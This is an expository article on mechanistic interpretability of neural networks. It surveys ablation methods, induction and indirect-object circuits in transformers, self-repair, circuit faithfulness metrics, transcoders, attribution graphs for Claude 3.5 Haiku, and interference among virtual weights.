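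Removing parts one at a time is also a weak experiment. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) showed this in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, using a small network they had evolved to play *Space Invaders*. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Removing the connection from one neuron, node 0, back to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection. Yet removing node 0 entirely, which also removed that connection, did almost no harm.

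Node 0 is the output for "do nothing". Another neuron, node −4, excites it, and the self-connection holds it down. Without the self-connection, node 0 takes over and the player freezes. Removing node −4's input to node 0 as well restores normal play. If normal play counts as 1 and freezing as 0, the possibilities are:

| Self-connection | Input from node −4 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 |
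| Removed | Present | 0 |
| Present | Removed | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 |

Fakhar and Hilgetag measured each part's contribution with the Shapley value, which is the average change in performance when the part is added, over every order in which the parts could be added. In this simplified version, adding the self-connection doesn't change performance if it comes first and raises it by 1 if it comes second, so its value is +½. Adding the input lowers performance by 1 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so its value is −½. Removing only the input would have suggested that it does nothing.

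This criticism applies fully to transformers, where other components can also make up for a missing one. Researchers can ablate any combination of parts, but N parts have 2ᴺ combinations, and even the 6502 has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the parts. They also point out that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes.

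Testing a specific hypothesis gets closer to showing what a part computes. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for an adder if they had known processors contain them. An experimenter who suspected that a region was an adder could feed it pairs of numbers and check whether it produced their sums. Kording called for better theories and for experiments that isolate one behaviour when asked for solutions in *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a public question-and-answer session.

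Such tests are hard in a brain but straightforward in a transformer, where researchers can set the input to any component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, presents circuit analysis as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, describe what the parts do and then validate the description. Jonas and Kording never reached the last step, because none of their analyses produced a claim as specific as "these transistors add". Activation patching is an intervention and can refute a claim about what a component does, so Seol is unfair to group it with attention maps as a method that only shows correlations.

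The harder problem is knowing which hypotheses to test. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that testing a chip's modules one by one and then adding the wiring diagram might satisfy an engineer as a description, but asks what the modules of a brain would be. Nobody has a full list of a transformer's modules either.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip, whereas brains evolved and keep changing as they learn. The chip is also separate from its software, so studying the transistors alone could not have revealed the rules of *Donkey Kong*, which are in the game's program. In this respect a transformer is more like a brain, because training stores what the model has learned in the weights, where researchers can look for it.

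However, the chip should have been easier to understand because people designed it. It has one kind of transistor, no noise, and modules that were deliberately kept distinct. Training a transformer does not guarantee distinct modules, so there is no obvious reason to expect the methods that failed on the chip to do better on a transformer.

### Reading the chip with the right concepts

No one appears to have recovered the chip's full organisation with the methods of neuroscience since then. Fakhar and Hilgetag later tested better ways of removing parts, but on a different system. The 2021 definition of reverse engineering provided a standard for success, but it was not applied to the 6502.

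According to NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/Balazs' schematic and documents*, however, Beregnyei Balazs had already derived a circuit schematic from a photograph of a chip made with the 6502's masks, written notes on how the circuits work, and presented the results in 2011. The photograph contained no recordings of the chip's activity. But the chip's instruction set was public, and people trained in electronics know what inverters, registers and adders look like in transistors.

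## Attention heads: circuits read from weights and circuits found by intervention

Researchers come closest to knowing what to look for in a transformer when they study its attention heads, as Balazs knew what to look for in the 6502. A head mostly multiplies vectors by fixed matrices, and anyone with the weights can multiply those matrices together without running the model on any text.

### The two matrices of a head

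A head at position i computes a score for each position j up to and including its own:

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

x_i and x_j are the residual stream at positions i and j. W_Q turns x_i into a "query" and W_K turns x_j into a "key", and the score is high when the key matches the query. Softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which are the entries A_ij of the attention pattern.

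W_Q and W_K always act together, so Elhage and colleagues combine them into one query-key matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which determines which positions a head attends to. The output-value matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head copies from those positions.

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the heads receive little besides token embeddings, so both matrices translate into tables of tokens. With W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding matrix, the tables are

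W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E and W_U W_OV W_E.

The first table shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier token. The second shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest ones.

The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. One head can attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep" and raise the logits of "mind" and "bay", which helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the head's output depends only on the token it attends to, so it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

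To summarise such a large table, Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues. If M is the output-value table and Mv = λv with λ positive, then v is a mixture of tokens that raises its own logits, which is a form of copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied. The measure can mislead, as they acknowledge. For example, the two-token table

M = [−1 −3; 2 4]

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet the −1 in its top left corner means that the first token lowers its own logit.

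### The induction circuit

In a model with two layers, a head in the second can use what a head in the first has written. The earlier output can enter the later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues measure each kind of link with a composition score,

‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖),

where W₁ is the earlier head's output-value matrix, W₂ is the relevant matrix of the later head, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The score is zero if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier one writes to.

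In a two-layer model without MLPs, one link stood out. A single first-layer head fed the keys of several second-layer heads, which Elhage and colleagues named induction heads. These heads continue repeated sequences. Suppose the text so far is "A B … A", where A and B are any two tokens:

1. At the position of B, the first-layer head attends to the previous token, A, and adds information about it to the stream.
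2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query for A. The key at B's position fits, because it now contains the information that the token before B was A. The head therefore attends to B.
3. The induction head's output-value matrix copies B, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

A one-layer model cannot do this in the same way, because its keys contain no information about which token came before.

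If this account is right, two products of matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. One is the induction head's output-value table, which has to copy. The other is the query-key table as it applies to the first-layer head's output,

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E,

with W_QK from the induction head and W_OV from the head before it. This table has to match each token with itself. In the model, the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both measures. A large composition score does not guarantee this, because it measures the size of a link and ignores its sign.

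Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow which do not help there, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier. This was a demanding test of the mechanism, which the weights also supported. But the weights alone did not suggest the whole mechanism. Elhage and colleagues introduce it through the heads' attention patterns on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, and then use the weights to check it.

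Although the weights were known exactly, a bug in the analysis code made the first published diagram of the composition scores wrong. The corrected diagram keeps the main link and adds others, including links to two of the induction heads from a second first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. An ablation separately supported one conclusion from the faulty diagram, that links through values hardly matter in this model. Removing every path that passed through two heads' output-value matrices in succession made little difference to the model's predictions.

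Later work has looked inside the heads. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses attention-only models trained on a two-step version of the task and describes their circuits in terms of particular structures within the weight matrices. Some of these structures improve accuracy slightly by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens, a detail that is lost when the smallest unit of analysis is a whole head.

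All these models lack MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. An MLP is non-linear, so researchers cannot reduce it to a product of weight matrices, and in ordinary models the token tables are only approximations.

### Inferring a head's role from its parameters

The approximation is often good enough to identify what a head does. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) calculated the output-value table for every head in six language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They checked the tables for 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. A head's score for a relation is the share of known word pairs for which the second word is among the top entries in the first word's row. A head that puts the correct capital in the top 10 for 40 of 100 countries scores 0.4. They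 counted any head that scored above 0.15 as implementing the relation.

They compared these scores with the heads' outputs when the model ran on short prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.95 for copying names, 0.85 for capitals, and only 0.49 for linking products to companies. For giving a word's last letter, it was 0.67 when they forced each head to attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 with normal attention. The correlation is lower with normal attention because the output-value table shows what a head would output if it attended to a word, but not whether it does attend to it.

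As a causal test, they removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B, and compared this with removing as many random heads. The last column shows the accuracy on other relations before and after the removal:

| Relation | Full model | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
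| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.92 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Copying any token | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |

The result for capitals is remarkable given that the method picks the heads without running the model. But it applies to a large group of heads and doesn't show that each of them matters. For comparatives, removing the heads also considerably damaged other abilities.

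A list of relations will miss any function that nobody thought to include, so Elhelo and Geva also gave GPT-4o the strongest entries in each table and asked it to describe any pattern. It found one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60 to 96% in the middle and upper layers but only 20 to 60% in the early and final ones. Early heads probably prepare information for later layers in a form that does not correspond to words. The method also ignores the query-key matrix, so it cannot show when a head will perform its function.

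### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers can also work in the opposite order, first choosing a behaviour and then looking for the parts of the model responsible for it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, rated the right name as more likely than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. The team measured performance by the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56.

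They traced the circuit backwards from the output using a method they named path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output everywhere, so it measures the head's influence over all paths. Path patching sends the replacement to only one chosen target, such as the logits or another head's queries, without passing through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so there was no right answer. If the logit difference falls, the direct route from that head to that target matters.

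The team first looked for heads that write directly to the logits, then for heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token heads | Copy "John" to the position after the first "John" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to that next position and also signal the repetition |
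| S-inhibition heads | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model because they count each head separately at each position in the sentence. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144.

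After locating the name mover heads by intervention, "Interpretability in the Wild" used their weights to help confirm what they did. It took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a name mover's output-value matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

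The induction heads were a surprise. In the two-layer model, an induction head predicts that the token that followed the earlier "A" will come next. Here, later heads use its output to locate the first "John". Someone who correctly identified these heads from their weights would still have misunderstood their role in this task, because that role depends on which later heads use their output.

When the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. It did worse on a test of completeness, in which the team removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the two. A worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference. The full model therefore has ways of doing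 the task that the circuit lacks.

The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence made GPT-2 rank the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra mention was of John. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

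### Looking for the same circuit in the weights

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that composition scores would not have revealed the interactions already established between these heads, because interacting pairs in GPT-2 small did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

A rough calculation shows how a real link can get lost. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and each head reads from and writes to 64 of them. If two heads use 64 random directions each, all with equal strength, their composition score is about

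√(64 × 64 / 768) / 64 = 0.036.

Suppose one of the directions the first head writes to is exactly one the second head reads. The score rises only to about 0.039, which would be easy to miss among thousands of pairs. If we score the first head's directions one at a time, the shared direction gets 1/8, or 0.125, and the others still average about 0.036.

Merullo and colleagues similarly used the singular value decomposition to split a head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. This made the links between heads visible, and one component of an S-inhibition head scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its link to a name mover. Removing the top component from a single inhibition head usually weakened the name mover's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%. Starting from one such component, the team could identify much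 of Wang and colleagues' circuit from the weights.

They had to start from a known inhibition head, though, and the method did not work for every kind of link. No component stood out between a previous-token head and an induction head, even though that link had stood out in the two-layer model. Scores for queries and keys are also unavailable in models with rotary position embeddings. This common design rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so there is no single query-key matrix to multiply.

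Merullo and colleagues also found a strong link that nobody had described, from head 3 in layer 8 to one of the name movers. As in a connectome, the link was much easier to find than its function, which the weights did not show. Running the model showed that the head attended to plausible continuations. For example, at "eating" it attended to an earlier "pork", but at "drinking" it did not. When they artificially added the head's output to the stream, the name mover's attention changed only slightly, and not in every example.

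Elhelo and Geva's results for the same model show the opposite gap. From their tables, they correctly identified the name movers and negative name movers, but they also found 25 other heads that can copy or suppress names and are not in the published circuit. Those heads may work in other tasks or be spare capacity for this one.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they removed all the name movers at once. They expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the right name.

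*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same behaviour in factual recall, where removing one attention layer makes another contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers had backups, but the repair was incomplete, so removing these heads still had a small effect.

Ablation understates what a part does when later parts compensate for its removal, which is called self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and removing it makes a later head add 1.5 more than usual. The logit then falls by only 0.5, a quarter of the removed head's direct contribution. In the worm, a second path could similarly hide the effect of a working synapse. In a transformer, however, a researcher can measure the head's direct contribution or hold the later heads fixed while removing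 it.

Holding the later heads fixed causes a different error, making heads that work mainly by influencing other heads seem unimportant. The backup heads are also hard to find while the name movers are working. Wang and colleagues had to damage the model before they could find them with path patching. It is debatable whether heads that take over only after damage belong in an explanation of the undamaged model.

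### Scores that depend on the ablation

Researchers test a circuit by switching off everything outside it. Zero ablation sets the other outputs to zero, mean ablation replaces them with their averages over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces them with their values from another prompt. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since later parts of the model may rely on a component's usual output. An average avoids this problem but can retain information that the ablation was meant to remove, as it did in flyvis. In Wang and colleagues' test, the averages still encoded that a name stood at a certain position.

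*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retests the indirect-object circuit using different ablation methods. Faithfulness changed when the researchers removed individual connections instead of whole heads. It was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. It also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages for mean ablation. The researchers conclude that the choice of ablation changes which computation the circuit has to perform.

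A common formula for faithfulness compares the circuit with both the full model and a model in which everything is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this version:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_ablated) / (m_full − m_ablated),

where m is a measure such as the logit difference, averaged over prompts. If the full model scores 3.5 and the circuit 3.0, faithfulness is 86% when the ablated model scores 0, but 80% when it scores 1. A percentage therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the ablation.

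The largest discrepancy comes from which connections researchers keep when they test a circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, point out that most studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one or two of them. In their experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

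### Several circuits for one behaviour

Early studies usually referred to "the" circuit for a task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained MLPs on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and kept the networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network with two hidden layers of three neurons contained 85 different circuits, each of which computed XOR perfectly on its own.

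Each circuit also had about 536 possible interpretations on average. Even a single neuron can have several. For example, a neuron's activity might be 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. It computes OR if the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", but AND if the cutoff is 1.5, and both interpretations fit its activity exactly.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in parts that don't affect the output, so there may be fewer than 85 distinct mechanisms. The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, at least up to four. Language models learn far more than four functions, so it was unclear how much of this degeneracy would remain in them.

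*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the indirect-object task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing connections from an earlier result. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two combined.

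Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms, all active in normal operation, with no indispensable core. Their results give reasons to doubt this. The two circuits share about twice as many connections as expected by chance, since two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Removing the first circuit's connections from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, roughly chance, although more than 90% of the second circuit remained. If the two were independent, the second should have kept working, unless the remaining connections interfered with it. When the team intersected many such circuits until only 11 connections were left, those 11 still achieved over 90% accuracy.

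They reduced this core further, to a chain of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. The chain runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified that head as a negative name mover, which normally works against the right answer. None of the three connections feeds the head's queries or keys, so it probably attends to all positions equally and lowers the logit of every name in the prompt. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the logit for "John" would fall further, leaving "Mary" as the answer. Neither paper tests this explanation, but if it is correct, the small circuit solves the task by a method that the full model does not use.

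When Chen and colleagues treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found accurate circuits for each that used none of the three core connections. Part of the variety among acceptable circuits came from requiring them to reproduce too little of the model's behaviour. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by only 6% when they just had to choose the right name, but by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

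Two circuits with different connections can also perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a repeated sequence, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, although the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, which suggested specialisation. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by the circuits for most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same procedure did detect a difference in small transformers that the team had trained to use two separate mechanisms.

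We can therefore tell whether two circuits differ in substance by testing each on the other's prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this with variants of the same task, and circuits often failed to transfer. For some pairs of variants of the indirect-object task, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant's prompts. So a model may have several mechanisms for what a researcher regards as one task, as well as several circuits for one mechanism.

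A circuit may also not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers varied little between examples of a task, but removing one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as on its own. Circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task, but varied too much between examples to describe the task in general.

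Franco, Rohr and Crovella (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work at a level between these two and combine weights with behaviour. They run the model once on a prompt and decompose each query-key matrix to find the few directions in the residual stream that made a head attend where it did. They then trace those directions back to the components that wrote them, without ablating or patching anything. On the indirect-object task, the resulting circuits varied with the structure of the sentence. Across four languages, the same heads tended to appear, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

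## Large weights that do nothing: Claude 3.5 Haiku and a one-layer transformer

An MLP layer is harder to interpret from its weights than an attention head, because its neurons are non-linear and often respond to several unrelated things.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by training a substitute for the MLP layer, known as a transcoder. It receives the same input x as the layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output, but it has many more units, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero:

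z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector e, which is its row of W_enc, determines what it responds to. Its decoder vector d, which is its column of W_dec, determines what it writes to the residual stream. When the researchers inspected 50 random features from one transcoder, they found a clear pattern in 41.

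If attention is not involved, the contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer is

z_i × (d_i · e_j).

The virtual weight between the two features is the product d_i · e_j, which stays fixed while the activation z_i changes with the text. Replacing d_i with a token's embedding gives the weight from that token to feature j. For one feature in GPT-2, the tokens with the largest weights included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could tell, without running the model on any text, that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

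Patching on a single prompt could show that this surname feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether Polish surnames always do. A complete table of virtual weights would help answer such questions for every prompt at once. Ameisen and colleagues call such a table an estimate of the model's "connectome", but when they computed one, many of its largest entries made no sense.

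### Why unrelated features get connected

Features outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so their directions can't all be at right angles. If two random vectors have length 1 in d dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis. Their dot product is then the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical overlap is 1/√d. With 256 dimensions, this is 1/16, or about 0.06. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes the same scaling in networks that store many more features than they have dimensions.

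An overlap of 0.06 hardly matters for one pair. But 4,096 features and 4,096 possible next tokens make 16.8 million pairs, and if the directions were random, roughly 850 of them would overlap by more than 0.25. Someone who sorts the virtual weights by size could find these chance overlaps mixed in with the connections the model uses.

Suppose a model has to pass three features, A, B and C, through a stream with only two dimensions, and each feature should activate only its own copy on the other side. The model can space their directions 120° apart. The weight from each feature to its own copy is then 1, and the weight to each of the other copies is cos 120° = −0.5. When A is active alone with strength 1, its copy receives 1. The copies of B and C receive −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the unwanted weights do nothing. When A and B are active together, each of their copies receives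 only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

If A and B rarely occur together, this error does little harm. Removing the −0.5 weight between them would require turning A to a right angle with B. That would put A 150° from C and strengthen the weight between A and C to −0.87. Training cannot adjust one virtual weight by itself, because all of them come from the same few directions.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two copies of a small network that passes 100 features through 20 dimensions, starting each copy from different random values. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version of the network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated the two kinds.

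Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary, but it gives two useful definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and the value it would have if the model could set every weight freely. The second is based on removing the weight and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. Neither is practical in a large model, because the number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A model with 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs.

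### Tracing one prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Interference is much less of a problem on a single prompt, because an inactive feature contributes nothing however large its weights are. According to Olah and colleagues, this was the main reason for developing attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a map of how the active features influence each other and the model's answer on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

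1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
2. They run the original model on the prompt, hold its attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, and calculate the direct effect of each active feature on later ones. These effects are the edges of the graph and include routes through the attention heads.
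3. They add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the features and errors together give exactly the model's output.
4. They prune the graph. After making all edges positive and scaling the inputs to each node to add up to 1, they use the series A + A² + A³ + … to sum each node's influence on the answer over all paths. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges.
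5. They group features with similar roles by hand and test the resulting account by intervening on the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to an unfinished sentence whose correct ending is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to the answer. When the team inhibited the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features became less active, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

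The Sacramento result is strong evidence for an intermediate step, because the graph predicted a change in the model's actual answer. The method guarantees some of the other agreement between graphs and interventions, because it forces the direct effect of one feature on another to match the graph. Only effects further downstream test the graph. In the smaller of the two models that Ameisen and colleagues studied, an 18-layer research model, a feature's influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it. The graph's predictions matched the original model less closely over successive layers.

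Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Some graphs fail because error nodes dominate, and others because the method does not explain the attention patterns. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It does not show the induction circuit, which finds that word because "Aunt" came before it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

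### Weights that hold for every prompt

To get a description that does not depend on the prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also examined the virtual weights themselves. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature writes at several layers, so its virtual weight to a later feature is

V = (sum of its decoder vectors for the layers in between) · (encoder vector of the later feature).

A feature in the 18-layer model that promotes names of games illustrates the problem. Some of its strongest connections were to another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee, but many of the others were to features with no clear relation to games.

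To find out how many connections are ever used, researchers took 1,000 features that appear in graphs for addition problems and checked all of their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Among the smallest weights, often fewer than one in ten joined features that were ever active together. More surprisingly, many of the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, also joined features that were never active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes this result to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original appendix reports it for the 18-layer model.

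A connection can go unused in a sample for reasons other than interference. The sample may lack the rare texts on which the two features it connects are active together. A large negative weight can also prevent the two features from firing together, in which case it is working as it should.

One way to filter the weights is to multiply each by a measure of how often the features are active together. Let a_i be the activation of the source feature, a_j that of the target, and E an average over many tokens. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

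ERA = V × E[a_i, counted only where a_j > 0].

Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so Ameisen's team also introduced a target-weighted version, TWERA, which gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

TWERA = V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j].

Suppose a chess feature connects to a feature for naming games with weight 0.1 and to a tax-law feature with weight 1. The game feature fires with strength 1 on 5% of tokens, and the chess feature always has strength 2 on those tokens. The TWERA of their connection is 0.1 × (0.05 × 2)/0.05 = 0.2. If the chess and tax-law features never fire together, the TWERA of their connection is 0, even though its weight is ten times larger.

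Sorting by TWERA moved many unrelated features away from the top of the game feature's list, and many more of the remaining connections made sense. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used TWERA to trace back from features for harmful requests in general to features for specific kinds of harm, a structure that no single prompt would show.

TWERA gave some tiny weights high scores because their features are often active together, so its ranking reflects correlations as well as wiring. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that this makes the result depend on the dataset. TWERA can also miss inhibition. If the chess feature had a weight of −5 to the tax feature and always silenced it, E[a_i a_j] would be zero and so would the score. Calcium recordings undercount inhibition in the worm for a similar reason.

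Restricting the features to a narrow subject also removes much of the interference. Ameisen and colleagues examined the 2,931 features of the 18-layer model that are prominent in two-digit addition and could interpret most of the virtual weights between them. For example, a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 has a positive weight to features for sums ending in 5. Outside such narrow subjects, they found the global connections mostly hard to understand, partly because simple virtual weights leave out all the routes through attention.

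### Expanding a small transformer into 331 million weights

Unused connections and odd-looking weights only suggest interference. To demonstrate it, researchers have to show that a specific large weight makes a trained model worse, which requires a model small enough to test thoroughly. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer for this purpose. It has about 2.9 million parameters, with four attention heads, an MLP with 1,024 neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They left out the normalisation that most transformers use, so every path is a fixed product of matrices.

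They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out all the paths between tokens, features and logits. The input side has 5,120 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary and each of 1,024 positions in the text. These dimensions determine the number of weights in each family:

| What the weights connect | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
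| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs, for attention scores | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |
| Total | | 331.4 million |

The expanded model contains more than 100 virtual weights for every original parameter. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, it gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer.

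### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. They estimate this as the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)].

Here a lists the amounts the weight adds to each logit, and Var_p is their variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities p. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The name "Fisher effectiveness" comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits.

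For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of a single token j, the formula simplifies to

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)].

Suppose a token has a weight of 3 to a continuation with a probability of 0.0001, and a weight of 1 to a continuation with a probability of 0.2. Whenever the token occurs, the values are ½ × 9 × 0.0001 = 0.00045 and ½ × 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, respectively. The smaller weight has almost 180 times the effect, because the larger weight promotes a continuation that remains very unlikely.

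Weights that feed into features need more care because a negative weight may keep a feature from activating. The researchers recalculate the feature's activation without the weight and count the difference, so their measure includes connections that switch a feature off, which TWERA would not count. For the newline feature whose position inputs nearly cancel, the most effective weights by this measure are mostly negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention indicates that the text is code, and the negative weights stop the feature from firing on spaces and tabs.

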